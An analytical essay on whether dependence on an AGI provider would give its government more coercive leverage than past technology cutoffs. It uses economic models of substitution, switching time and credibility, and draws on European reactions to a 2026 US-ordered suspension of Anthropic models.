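# Would Dependence on an AGI Provider Give More Leverage than Earlier Technology Cutoffs?

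## How dependence becomes leverage

In a technology cutoff, a government or company deliberately denies or reduces a technology service to users who rely on it. Western governments shut Russian banks out of SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other international payment instructions. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. From 2019 American export rules kept Google's apps and services off new Huawei phones.

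Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. If one company or state ran such a system and decided who could use it, users would also risk being cut off. Governments already worry about losing access to existing AI. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said she wanted to make sure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

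Leverage is the ability to change what others do by imposing a loss on them or threatening to. The sender is the party that threatens or imposes the cutoff, and the target is the party that bears it. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) argues that leverage is limited because a target gives in only if doing so costs it less than refusing. A cutoff that would cost a country 1 percent of its income therefore can't force a concession that the country values at 2 percent, however many of its citizens use the service.

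### Hubs and chokepoints

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace the power to impose such losses to the shape of networks. Networks of money, goods and information tend to grow hubs because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections, a payment network becomes more useful as more banks join it, and organisations in the middle learn faster than those at the edge. Firms build hubs for efficiency, usually without considering how governments might use them. But a user who wants to leave a hub has to persuade many others to leave at the same time, and a government with authority over the hub can exploit that. Farrell and Newman call such a government's capacity to limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub the "chokepoint effect", and its capacity to watch what passes through the hub the "panopticon effect". Drezner (2020),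 in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the general condition as one in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

A government has this power only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman compare bank messaging, where the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut others off, with the internet. On the internet, in their 2019 assessment, the United States could collect information but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states. For AI, it does have legal means to cut off access. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, identifies sanctions and export controls (laws that require a government licence before a technology may go to foreign persons or places)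 as the basis of the American power to disable a service. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to two models.

It is less clear that AI has hubs in Farrell and Newman's sense, which excludes markets where many suppliers sell a commodity and no shared infrastructure is necessary. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a firm that drafts contracts with an AI model doesn't similarly need its competitors to use the same model, so it can leave on its own. Scale may concentrate AI supply instead. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, list AI with payment systems among the sectors where economies of scale, and the advantages of using what others use, bring dependence along with the gains from trade. If scale is the main cause, an AI chokepoint would depend on few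 organisations being able to build the best systems, and a competent rival would weaken it faster than a rival payment network weakens SWIFT.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Heavy use of a service is a poor guide to how much harm losing it would cause. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, the loss an actor suffers from an outside change before it alters its policies, from vulnerability, the loss that remains after it has adapted as well as it can.

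Suppose two tax offices answer letters with the same AI model, and the provider withdraws it overnight. Both stop answering letters, so they are equally sensitive. One office has kept experienced clerks and a second system that it tests every quarter, and a month later it is nearly back to normal. The other let its clerks go and built its databases around the lost model. This second office is far more vulnerable, though a survey of AI use the day before would have found no difference between them. Vulnerability usually matters more for bargaining, because a target that expects to recover can wait out the cutoff. The exception is irreversible harm, as in a hospital or an army in battle, where the first days may decide the outcome.

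Keohane and Nye usually get the credit for the distinction, but Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, points out that the international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz had already drawn it in 1970. He also traces the idea behind vulnerability much further back, to a seventeenth-century remark about depending on foreign countries for hemp. Its most important modern statement is the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to maximise its hold over its neighbours. Hirschman's central claim, which Baldwin quotes, is that the influence country A gains over country B through trade depends first of all on B's total gain from that trade, because B would be poorer by that amount if the trade stopped.

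A country's exposure to a provider equals what it gains from that provider over its next best option. A provider that improves its product relative to the alternatives therefore strengthens its threat, even if it does nothing hostile. If two providers offer AGI of similar quality, a country may gain enormously from AGI but very little from using one provider rather than the other, so neither provider can make much of a threat by acting alone. For this reason, Hirschman advised smaller trading countries to avoid having too large a share of their trade with any one great power.

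### Four quantities

Leverage depends on how much the user would lose in a cutoff, how long the user would need to replace the service, how much the cutoff would hurt the party imposing it, and how credible the threat is.

The damage from a cutoff depends on both the size of the loss and the time it takes to switch to a substitute. Suppose a ministry loses 10 units of value a month while it has no substitute, and 2 units a month once it has moved to a somewhat worse one. If the move takes three months, the ministry loses 72 units over two years (30 before the move and 42 after). If the move takes twelve months, it loses 144, twice as much, even though the service and the substitute are the same. Preparation shortens the move, so a tested fallback reduces leverage even if nobody ever uses it.

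The sender loses sales and risks retaliation, and other countries react to what they see. In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), each country that expects coercion subsidises its own alternative and restricts the dominant foreign service until it no longer uses that service at all. All of these countries would have been better off without the coercion and the defences against it. The paper therefore concludes that a dominant power can gain from binding itself to use its position sparingly.

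Credibility is the target's estimate of what the sender will do. Roughly, a target gives in when p × L is greater than the cost of complying, where L is the loss from the cutoff and p is how much more likely the cutoff becomes if the target refuses. If L is 72 and p is one quarter, the sender can extract concessions worth at most 18. p is low when the cutoff would badly hurt the sender, or when the target expects the cutoff whether or not it complies. To win concessions, the sender therefore needs the target to believe both its threat to cut off the service and its promise to keep the service running if the target complies.

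The strongest threats may never turn into cutoffs, because the target complies first. Clayton and colleagues treat this as a basic obstacle to measuring economic power. The historical record of cutoffs therefore leans towards cases in which the target held out, and will tend to understate what threats achieve. Full compliance almost never occurs, so Baldwin's test, as *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises it, is to compare an economic measure with what would have happened without it. By that test, a cutoff that only slows a rival or raises its costs may still have worked.

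### Why near-monopoly counts for so much

How much does the sender's market share matter? Clayton and colleagues use a standard model of a buyer who spreads spending over imperfect substitutes. Write s for the share of that spending that goes to the suppliers the buyer is about to lose. Write σ (sigma, greater than 1) for how easily the substitutes replace each other: a high σ means that they are nearly interchangeable, and a σ close to 1 means that hardly anything can stand in for anything else. Losing those suppliers multiplies the cost of getting the same amount of the whole bundle by

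(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

In this model each supplier contributes to the value of the bundle in proportion to its share of spending, so removing a share s leaves a fraction 1 − s. When σ = 5, the cost is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−1/4). It rises by about 19 percent if s is 0.5 and by about 78 percent if s is 0.9.

The table gives the factor for several shares. The outer columns use the values that Clayton and colleagues adopt for goods and non-financial services (σ = 6) and for finance (σ = 1.78).

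| Share of supply lost | σ = 6 | σ = 5 | σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 1.61 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 1.78 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 2.11 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.51 | 3.16 | 370 |

The factor falls fastest when a rival's market share is small, and this is the result that matters for chokepoints. With σ = 5, a rival that grows from 1 to 10 percent of the market lowers the factor from 3.16 to 1.78. Growing from 10 to 20 percent lowers it only to 1.50. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of a dominant power's coercion if an alternative provider has even 10 percent of the market.

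Neither of their σ values is an estimate for AI, where the choice of σ may matter more than the share. If models from different companies were close to interchangeable, with σ at 20, losing 90 percent of supply would raise the cost by only 13 percent. So we can't infer much about an AI provider's leverage from a large market share until we know how well other providers can do the same work.

The value of s also depends on who cuts off supply. Suppose three AI companies under the jurisdiction of one foreign government each receive 30 percent of a country's spending on AI. With σ = 5, one company's withdrawal raises the cost by about 9 percent, and a government order covering all three raises it by 78 percent. Clayton and colleagues make a similar comparison when they measure American power alone and then together with its allies, whose combined share of financial services exceeds 80 or 90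 percent in many countries.

The formula covers only the foreign part of the bundle. The full model also includes domestic suppliers, which limit the loss even when all foreign supply disappears, provided they can replace foreign ones well enough. It also weighs each input by its share of the budget. If a firm spends 2 percent of its input budget on a foreign service, has no domestic alternative, and loses suppliers with a 90 percent share at σ = 5, its total input costs rise by about 1.2 percent. If inputs absorb 80 percent of revenue, as the authors assume, its profits fall by about 4.5 percent. This assumes that the firm can make up for a more expensive service by using more of its other inputs. If everything else in the firm stops when the service stops, losing the service can do far more damage, even though it takes only 2 percent of the budget.

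The formula omits time and price changes, both of which matter a good deal for AGI. The paper assumes that buyers can fully rearrange their purchases, describes its horizon as the medium run, and leaves the time it takes to build alternatives to future research. In the terms used above, the formula measures something close to vulnerability and misses the first weeks of a cutoff. The paper also assumes that the target is small enough for prices to stay constant, so the remaining suppliers can serve it without charging more. If a cutoff hit many countries at once, the remaining 10 percent of AI supply might not have the computing capacity to serve them all.

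The formula also ignores quality thresholds. It treats a worse substitute as a more expensive way of getting the same result, but for some tasks a worse substitute can't get that result. A model that cannot find a flaw in a bank's software before an attacker does is of little use at any price. A provider with 40 percent of the general market may be the only supplier of a model that can do this. The relevant share is its share among systems good enough for the job, which can be 100 percent.

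The model also leaves out military rivalry, which Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger expressly set aside in their 2025 paper. Between rivals, a loss matters relative to what the other side keeps, and a country might accept heavy economic costs rather than see an adversary alone keep access to AGI. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) notes that the model does not explain where a dominant share comes from. Farrell and Newman's account of hubs is a better guide to that question.

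### Dependence on AGI

A user, whether a person, firm or state, depends on an AGI provider to the extent that losing the provider's service would leave the user worse off after a serious effort to replace it. This is dependence in the sense of vulnerability, which differs from how much AI the user consumes and from dependence on AGI as a technology. A country whose offices would stop working without AGI depends heavily on the technology, but it may depend only slightly on any one provider if it can move between several under different governments.

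There is no agreed test for AGI, so no user uncontroversially depends on it. The direct evidence on AI cutoffs comes from frontier models, the most capable systems available at a given time, and from the organisations that have built them into their work. This evidence can show how fast people switch and how governments behave when they control access. Conclusions about AGI have to be extrapolated from it, and they are least reliable where AGI would differ most from current models, for instance if it did work that no remaining employee knew how to do.

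Whether an AGI provider would hold more leverage than the operators of earlier systems depends on how deep the dependence would be, how replaceable the provider would be, and what form the restriction would take. The depth of dependence determines how much the target would lose. Replaceability depends on how long switching takes and whether any substitute is good enough. The form of the restriction mostly affects the sender's calculation. A provider could withdraw the service entirely, withhold only its newest version, or quietly lower the quality for chosen users, but a target that cannot tell it is being restricted has no reason to concede anything.

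## The case that dependence on AGI would go deeper

Those who expect AGI to give its owner exceptional leverage are mostly forecasting what future systems will do. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, warn that American and Chinese control of AI could reduce much of the world to "technological vassalage". But they accept that a cutoff today would do limited damage, because few hospitals, power grids or military systems depend on frontier AI. They expect a cutoff to do more damage as such systems come to rely on it. They worry most about "middle powers", countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom that have money and capable governments but lack the scale to build frontier systems alone.

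Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the argument further in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Combined with what other writers have added, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Payments, positioning and phone software each serve one function, while AGI would do part of nearly every job.
2. AGI would replace skilled workers, so nobody could take the work back.
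3. Countries with AGI would grow faster than countries without it, so the loss would widen every month.
4. In war and cyber conflict, a slightly worse system can mean defeat.
5. A country without AGI would have little left that the provider needs.
6. With a single provider, the country would have nowhere else to go.

The first five steps give a provider little leverage unless the sixth also holds.

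### One input to almost everything

In June 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on American orders, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI a technology as essential as electricity or the internet, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. Sixteen months earlier, *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025) had described AI as critical infrastructure comparable to both. In parliament, the deputy Paul Midy asked how the French would react if their reactors and electricity depended on a decision by Donald Trump. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, replied that losing access to such a model would compromise France's prosperity (official record, Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*). Philippe, Midy and Lescure were all arguing for a stronger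 European AI industry, and none offered evidence of how far France already relied on the models.

Losing electricity is dangerous because almost everything runs on it, nothing else can drive the same machines, and the supply has to be continuous. AI already meets the last condition fairly well. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that nobody can stockpile AI capabilities, since each query needs live access to the provider's infrastructure. Oil importers agreed after the 1973 crisis to hold emergency reserves, but a country that buys AI as an online service can't do the same. It could run a foreign model in a data centre on its own soil, but Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that the model would soon fall behind without updates and that the chips would need replacing. That decline would still be gradual, which would give the government more time to respond than a sudden stop would.

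The comparison also leaves out where electricity comes from. Most countries generate much of their own, so a country that depends on a foreign AGI provider would be more like one that imports all its power through a single cable.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how broadly a firm uses the technology. In the earlier example, losing most suppliers of a service that took 2 percent of a firm's input budget raised its total input costs by about 1.2 percent. If AGI took 30 percent of that budget, the same loss would raise them by about 19 percent. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and it could overstate or understate a firm's reliance on AGI. If AGI were very cheap, it might do a third of a firm's work for a tiny share of its budget, and spending would then be a poor measure of reliance.

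Breadth would produce deep dependence only if organisations used AGI for work that other work depends on, and got it from the same provider or from providers that one government controls. Researchers can already check both conditions by surveying adoption and studying outages. At present, the evidence that the economy relies heavily on the very best models is weak. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats the June suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch", but acknowledges in a footnote that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring significant productivity gains at this stage.

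### When nobody can take the work back

When a navigation service fails, a driver can still read a map. AGI could remove this kind of fallback, because an employer that has automated a whole profession's work has no reason to keep employing people who can do it. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect that a country cut off after becoming dependent could need months or years to find alternatives, while businesses lost functions overnight and government systems degraded.

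Lost skills would deepen dependence mainly by lengthening the time it takes to replace the service. The ministry in the earlier example lost 72 units of value over two years. If it could replace the service only with staff it had yet to recruit and train, and training took more than two years, it would lose 240 over the same period.

Expertise could start to disappear well before employers dismissed any experts. A profession that hires no beginners runs out of experienced members about a generation later, even if no employer decides to give up the skill. Leicht suggests subsidising junior jobs so that young people whose tasks AI can do still learn enough at work to become useful at other things. He proposes this to protect careers and limit social unrest, but it would also help preserve skills needed in a cutoff.

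This part of the argument holds only if AGI can do whole jobs and employers stop training people for them. The skills must also disappear before another AI system can do the same work, since a firm with a second capable system doesn't need its former staff. Studies of deskilling can test the early stages now, but the claim that an entire profession would disappear is about future systems. Leicht himself doubts that this would happen everywhere. He argues that AI companies would have limited computing power and might have better uses for it than displacing an arbitrary part of Germany's service sector.

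### A loss that grows each month

In most cutoffs, the monthly loss falls as the target adapts. If the growth argument is right, the monthly loss from an AGI cutoff would rise, because the countries that kept access would use AGI to get further ahead.

Leicht's version starts with a lead of a few months. A country whose AI finds a better material first can patent it, build with it, feed the test results back into the model and start the next round early. The feedback loop is tighter inside AI companies, which use their best unreleased models to build the next ones, spend the revenue on more computing power, and can stop competitors from using those models for the same purpose. Leicht says Anthropic has already limited the use of Fable 5 for research on frontier models.

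The effect of a fixed lead depends on how fast economies grow. If they grow at 3 percent a year, a country that is always six months behind is about 1.5 percent smaller than it would have been. If they double every year, the same lag leaves it 29 percent smaller. On Forethought's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a guest derives a pace of roughly one doubling a year for an economy that can reproduce itself with free labour.

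An essay on middle powers from Forethought, a research organisation, goes furthest. It describes a future in which American companies develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and, as a result, the United States produces, for example, 99 percent of world output. Nothing close to this scenario has happened. The reasoning behind the 99 percent figure comes from *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025).

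When two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson considers superexponential growth, in which growth itself speeds up over time. A simple rule, chosen here for its arithmetic, makes each country's growth rate proportional to its own output. If output starts at Y₀ and a is a constant, output after t years is

Y(t) = 1 / (1/Y₀ − a·t)

Suppose a is 0.1, the leader's initial output is 1, and the follower's is 0.5. The leader then starts out growing at 10 percent a year and the follower at 5 percent.

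| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 0.99 | 99% |

The leader's share rises slowly for most of the decade, then jumps to nearly 100%. The formula gives infinite output in year ten, so no real economy could follow it for long. The divergence also depends on the follower learning nothing from the leader. Davidson finds it fairly convincing that lagging countries might instead keep up by copying technology. Forethought's summary of his argument adds that the leader could outgrow the world "only if it was trying hard to do so". Withholding AGI would be one way of trying. In this scenario, the provider would have to restrict access to pull so far ahead, so its leverage wouldn't simply result from its lead.

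More conventional forecasts give a much smaller loss. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023. Goldman Sachs economists put the extra growth from AI at 1.5 percentage points a year, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek put it at 2.8. In a RAND model, embracing AI agents could add 3.8 points, though RAND presents its scenarios as a range of possible outcomes, not predictions. The table shows how much richer a country with that extra growth would become than one without it.

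| Extra growth a year | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1.5% | 16% |
| 2.8 points | 2.8% | 32% |
| 3.8 points | 3.8% | 45% |

A ten-year exclusion would be severe under any of these forecasts. A one-year cutoff would cost less than 4 percent of income, which a government might well accept to keep control of something it valued highly. Even that figure overstates one provider's leverage, because the forecasts measure the effect of having no AI at all, not of losing one provider's.

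Economists can already test whether firms with better models grow faster, and for how long, but they can't yet test whether growth would accelerate after AGI. The theory is also unsettled. A separate RAND report on early AGI contrasts the view that rivals would imitate the leader and catch up with the view that the leader could entrench itself permanently. Gabriel Attal, another former French prime minister, said that missing the AI revolution would mean the "general impoverishment" of France and Europe, as Erkul Dayanç (2026) reported in *Former French premier warns of ‘technological war’ over US limits on AI*. Leicht is more cautious. He agrees that falling behind is "not catastrophic in the near term", partly because a new product can take 24 months to leave the production line, whoever invents it first. Europeans might even become richer in absolute terms, but he worries that they would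 lose power relative to the United States.

### Contests in which second place loses

A small difference in model quality can decide the whole outcome of a contest, and the loser may have no chance to adapt afterwards. An air force that plans its defence with the second-best model may lose its aircraft, whereas a company that writes its reports with that model gets slightly worse reports.

Cyber defence is the closest present-day example of this dependence. The French AI and Digital Council describes Europe's over-reliance on foreign models as a first-order vulnerability when Europe loses access to the latest cybersecurity models, such as Mythos. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that an older model might be good enough for an attacker but not for a defender. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, but a defender has to find and close every weakness an attacker might use.

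A cutoff does this kind of harm only if the target's opponent keeps a comparable system. If the provider withdrew the model from everyone, attackers who relied on it would lose it too. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe several ways the target could still end up at a disadvantage: a great power could arm a proxy, a thief could steal the model, or a weaker system could be enough for the attack. All are plausible, but each requires an attacker with AI that the target lacks.

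Researchers can already measure much of this by giving defenders older models and attackers newer ones and counting how many flaws each side finds first. The military claim is harder to assess because it concerns weapons and planning systems that don't yet exist, and because the outcome of a war also depends on ammunition, geography and allies. Leicht himself thinks a lead in cyber capabilities alone would have a somewhat limited effect today.

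### Running out of things to bargain with

The United States can't currently cut off every country without harming itself. Advanced chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML that the United States cannot quickly replace, and South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI hardware. If threatened with a cutoff, either country could threaten to withhold these supplies.

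Leicht fears that a large enough gap would let the United States do far more harm by cutting another country off than that country could do in return. He imagines Washington wanting land, a military base or a natural resource from a government that could not refuse. At that point, he says, it becomes difficult to think of European countries as sovereign in any relevant sense.

The loss of skills, the growth gap and military weakness all raise L, the damage from a cutoff, while the loss of bargaining chips raises p, the credibility of the threat. If the target in the earlier example could no longer retaliate, and p rose from one quarter to three quarters, the most the sender could extract would rise from 18 to 54, even though the cutoff would do no more damage.

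A country might lose its bargaining power by selling the assets that provide it. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that a country's training data stops giving it leverage once AI companies have bought or copied it, whereas ASML's position lasts because customers continuously need its machines and expertise. Leicht also worries that American investors will buy European factories before the owners understand what AI will make the factories worth, or that American firms will find it easier to rebuild them at home. Forethought concludes that middle powers should press their demands early, since their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.

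The same essay suggests a drastic way to lock in a deal. Allies would keep supplying chips in return for AI access, and they would hold kill switches to destroy American data centres if the access stopped. It's hard to imagine the United States agreeing to this, but the proposal addresses a real problem. A provider that needs its allies' chips today may not need them after it has AGI, and the allies would then have no way to hold it to the agreement.

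The essay also gives the best counterargument, which is that AI needs factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted suppliers to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies also often keep only a small part of the gains. If both things stayed true, access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely. Leicht similarly thinks that a factory able to work closely with an advanced model could be almost as hard to build as the model. Some governments may also have electricity to offer, but *France's edge in AI race is cheap energy* (Marzolf and Herrero, 2026) reports that French presidential candidates from several parties want European companies to have preferential access to France's supply. That would leave less electricity for the exchange Leicht favours, in which a country hosts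 data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models.

The pessimistic case therefore requires AGI to make foreign factories and expertise replaceable before their owners can bargain with them. So far there is little evidence on whether it would. The case also requires the target to keep something that the provider wants but can do without, because a country with nothing to give would be weak but the provider would have little reason to coerce it.

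### Whether another provider exists

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that AI dependence is worse than oil dependence because many producers sell oil, while a handful of companies, sometimes a single person, can withdraw AI. The essay's own example of an energy shock weakens this contrast, because about a fifth of the world's daily oil and gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz and conflict with Iran had disrupted that flow. Attal instead likened AI dependence to oil dependence when he called Anthropic the Americans' Strait of Hormuz.

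AI supply is concentrated by country. Winter-Levy and Leicht put the combined American and Chinese share of global computing power at 90 percent. Forethought's plan for middle powers relies on there being a second supplier, since it says they should be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses them adequate access. Its essay calls China "the only other game in town", which makes the plan unattractive for American allies, though not impossible.

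The threat reaches full strength only if every capable alternative falls behind or comes under the same government's control. Leicht expects the alternatives to fall behind. He says developers of open models have stayed about four months behind leading companies by watching what they release and sometimes by training on their models' output, which becomes harder once those companies keep their best systems private. His prediction can be tested now by measuring whether the gap between restricted and freely available models is growing. If the gap stays at a few months, a country that lost its provider would be set back only a few months.

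## The case that it would be no deeper than earlier dependence

Sceptics doubt that any provider will stay far enough ahead for a cutoff to do lasting harm, or that a government would gain much by imposing one. Reiners (2026) calls European alarm over the June suspension "overblown" in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. The American government had removed its export controls on Fable 5 by early July (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*).

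Few of these writers discuss AGI itself. They argue from the market for current models and from how earlier technologies spread, so their conclusions apply to AGI only if it grows gradually out of that market and several firms sell it.

### Similar products from several sellers

When firms sell the same product and customers know it, the firms undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that AI models come unusually close to this textbook case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the front with models that behave alike. Customers can compare them on hundreds of public benchmarks, and software that sends requests to any provider has removed most of the work of switching. *The Commoditization of LLMs*, an older post from Communications of the ACM, argues more simply that switching is easy because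 users write their instructions in English whichever model they use.

Narayanan and Kapur write about profits, but their argument also applies to leverage, since both depend on how much better a provider is than the next best option. The ministry in the earlier example lost 72 units of value over two years because it needed three months to move to a noticeably worse service. If it could move in a week, to a model that left it only half a unit a month worse off, it would lose about 14 units. The provider could then use its threat to extract concessions worth less than 4 units, instead of 18.

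However, low margins only show that buyers can replace any one seller. Narayanan and Kapur put the typical net margin of airlines at 2 to 4 percent, but an island would be in serious trouble if one government could order every airline to stop flying there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so one order from Washington could cover all three.

### Copies that nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models offer some protection from Washington, because a user who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever its developer or any government later decides. Reiners describes Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run. Narayanan and Kapur add that a growing share of uses doesn't need the best model. If they are right, the lag of a few months that Leicht sees in open models would matter little to many users.

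In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, says that if Europe trails by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not be worth an all-out race. By the same logic, a European government shouldn't make a large concession to avoid falling a few points behind.

How much a slightly weaker model matters depends on the task. Suppose one model gets 98 percent of the steps in a job right, another gets 96 percent, and a single wrong step ruins the job. For one-step jobs the difference is small. For 50-step jobs, the better model succeeds 36 percent of the time and the other 13 percent. People who check the work between steps can close much of this gap, so Wachter's argument is strongest where someone is checking.

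### Leaving a payment network and leaving a model

It is much harder to leave a network like SWIFT than to leave an AI model. Suppose 1,000 banks share a messaging network, and each values it by the number of other banks it can reach. A bank that moves alone to a rival network with nine members can reach 9 banks instead of 999, however good the rival's software is. Even if 100 banks leave together, each keeps only about a tenth of its connections. But a firm that switches to an AI model that does its work 90 percent as well keeps 90 percent of the value, however many other firms switch.

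Economists call the bank's problem a network effect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to the same difference in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that social media apps need other users before they are worth joining, while a chatbot is useful from the first day.

AI companies might still benefit from something similar. *Contested Ground* (2025) describes how, in the internet markets of the 2000s and 2010s, more users gave firms better data, which improved their services, so established firms became hard to dislodge even when a competitor had a better product. The paper raises the question of whether generative AI will follow the same pattern. If it did, each customer would benefit from the others' use, and a new provider would start at a disadvantage.

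The absence of a network effect makes a model easier for users to leave than a payment network, but it also makes a selective cutoff less harmful to the sender. Expelling 10 of the 1,000 banks deprives every remaining bank, including the sender's own, of about 1 percent of its connections. Withdrawing a model from ten firms takes nothing away from the other users and frees computing power for them.

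### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change their workflows, staff and rules before they benefit from a new technology. They expect the delay to be longest where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to keep their doctors in charge.

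If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the sectors where a cutoff would be most dangerous will be the last to depend on AI. Governments would have years to prepare fallbacks. People would also keep more of their skills, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of most jobs to consist of controlling AI systems.

An organisation that keeps some skilled people may still have too few to do its work without AI. For example, an office might have ten clerks who each write ten letters a day. After adopting AI, it might keep two clerks to check a hundred model-drafted letters a day. If it lost the model, those two could at first write only twenty letters a day, a fifth of the office's usual output. They could train others, so the office would recover sooner than one with no clerks.

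Slow adoption could also end in deep dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. After that, owners could no longer go back to steam, as they could have when they had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The essay therefore gives a better argument about when dependence would become deep than about whether it would. The timing is also disputed, since the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

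### Dependence that already exists

Europe depended heavily on American technology before it used American AI models. Nolan cites European Commission and Parliament figures showing that the EU relies on non-EU countries for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing. If Washington could already cut off these services, being able to cut off AI models too might add little to the harm it could do.

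This argument leaves out credibility. Suppose that losing all American cloud services would do a country 100 units of harm, but refusing a demand would raise the chance of such a drastic cutoff by only 1 percentage point. The expected harm from refusing is then 1 unit. If losing the best AI models would do 20 units of harm, and refusing would raise the chance of that by 25 percentage points, the expected harm is 5 units. A government can therefore get more leverage from a smaller cutoff that it might really order than from a devastating one that it almost certainly wouldn't.

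Existing dependence also weakens the argument from open-weight models. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, note that running these models at scale usually requires proprietary chips and cloud services. A country can keep its copy of a model and still lose the computers it needs to run it. Meinhardt and colleagues, whose Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, also found that the "sovereign" AI products American companies sell to governments often rearrange dependence without ending it. They recommend "calibrating interdependence", which means accepting some foreign suppliers while keeping enough alternatives to have a choice.

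Many European companies already behave this way. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses Chinese, American and European models, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. The software company SAP has questioned whether fully local infrastructure is feasible or desirable. These choices suggest that companies consider the risk of a cutoff smaller than the benefit of better or cheaper tools. But each company considers only its own losses. If thousands of companies each accept a small risk from the same foreign government, their country faces a large risk.

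Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, thinks governments are wrong to want independence. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he argues that countries that rebuild existing AI systems at home will spend fortunes and still be a generation behind. He gives the example of 5G. The United States had no major maker of mobile network equipment, so it bought the equipment from allies and put its effort into the software and cloud services that run over it.

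Helberg has an obvious interest in foreigners buying American AI, though that doesn't make him wrong about the waste. The 5G comparison is weaker, because network equipment keeps working after delivery, at least for a while, but an online model stops working when the provider cuts off access. The United States could also put pressure on the allies that sold it the equipment, while most buyers of American AI can't put similar pressure on the United States. Reiners notes that Helberg doesn't address why Europeans want technological sovereignty.

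### Why a sender might hold back

Reiners argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do it in less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away. He reads the June order as a hurried response to an alleged jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), made with the only tool officials had. On this reading, Europe has an unreliable supplier, which differs from blackmail because a government can't prevent a cutoff by complying when nobody has demanded anything.

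Some of Reiners's own evidence counts against his view. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington hoping above all for guarantees of access to American chips and models, but got none. Reiners also describes Washington as reserving the right to use its dominance when convenient. American officials may want to keep their options open in a security emergency, but their refusal gives Europeans a reason to doubt that their access is safe.

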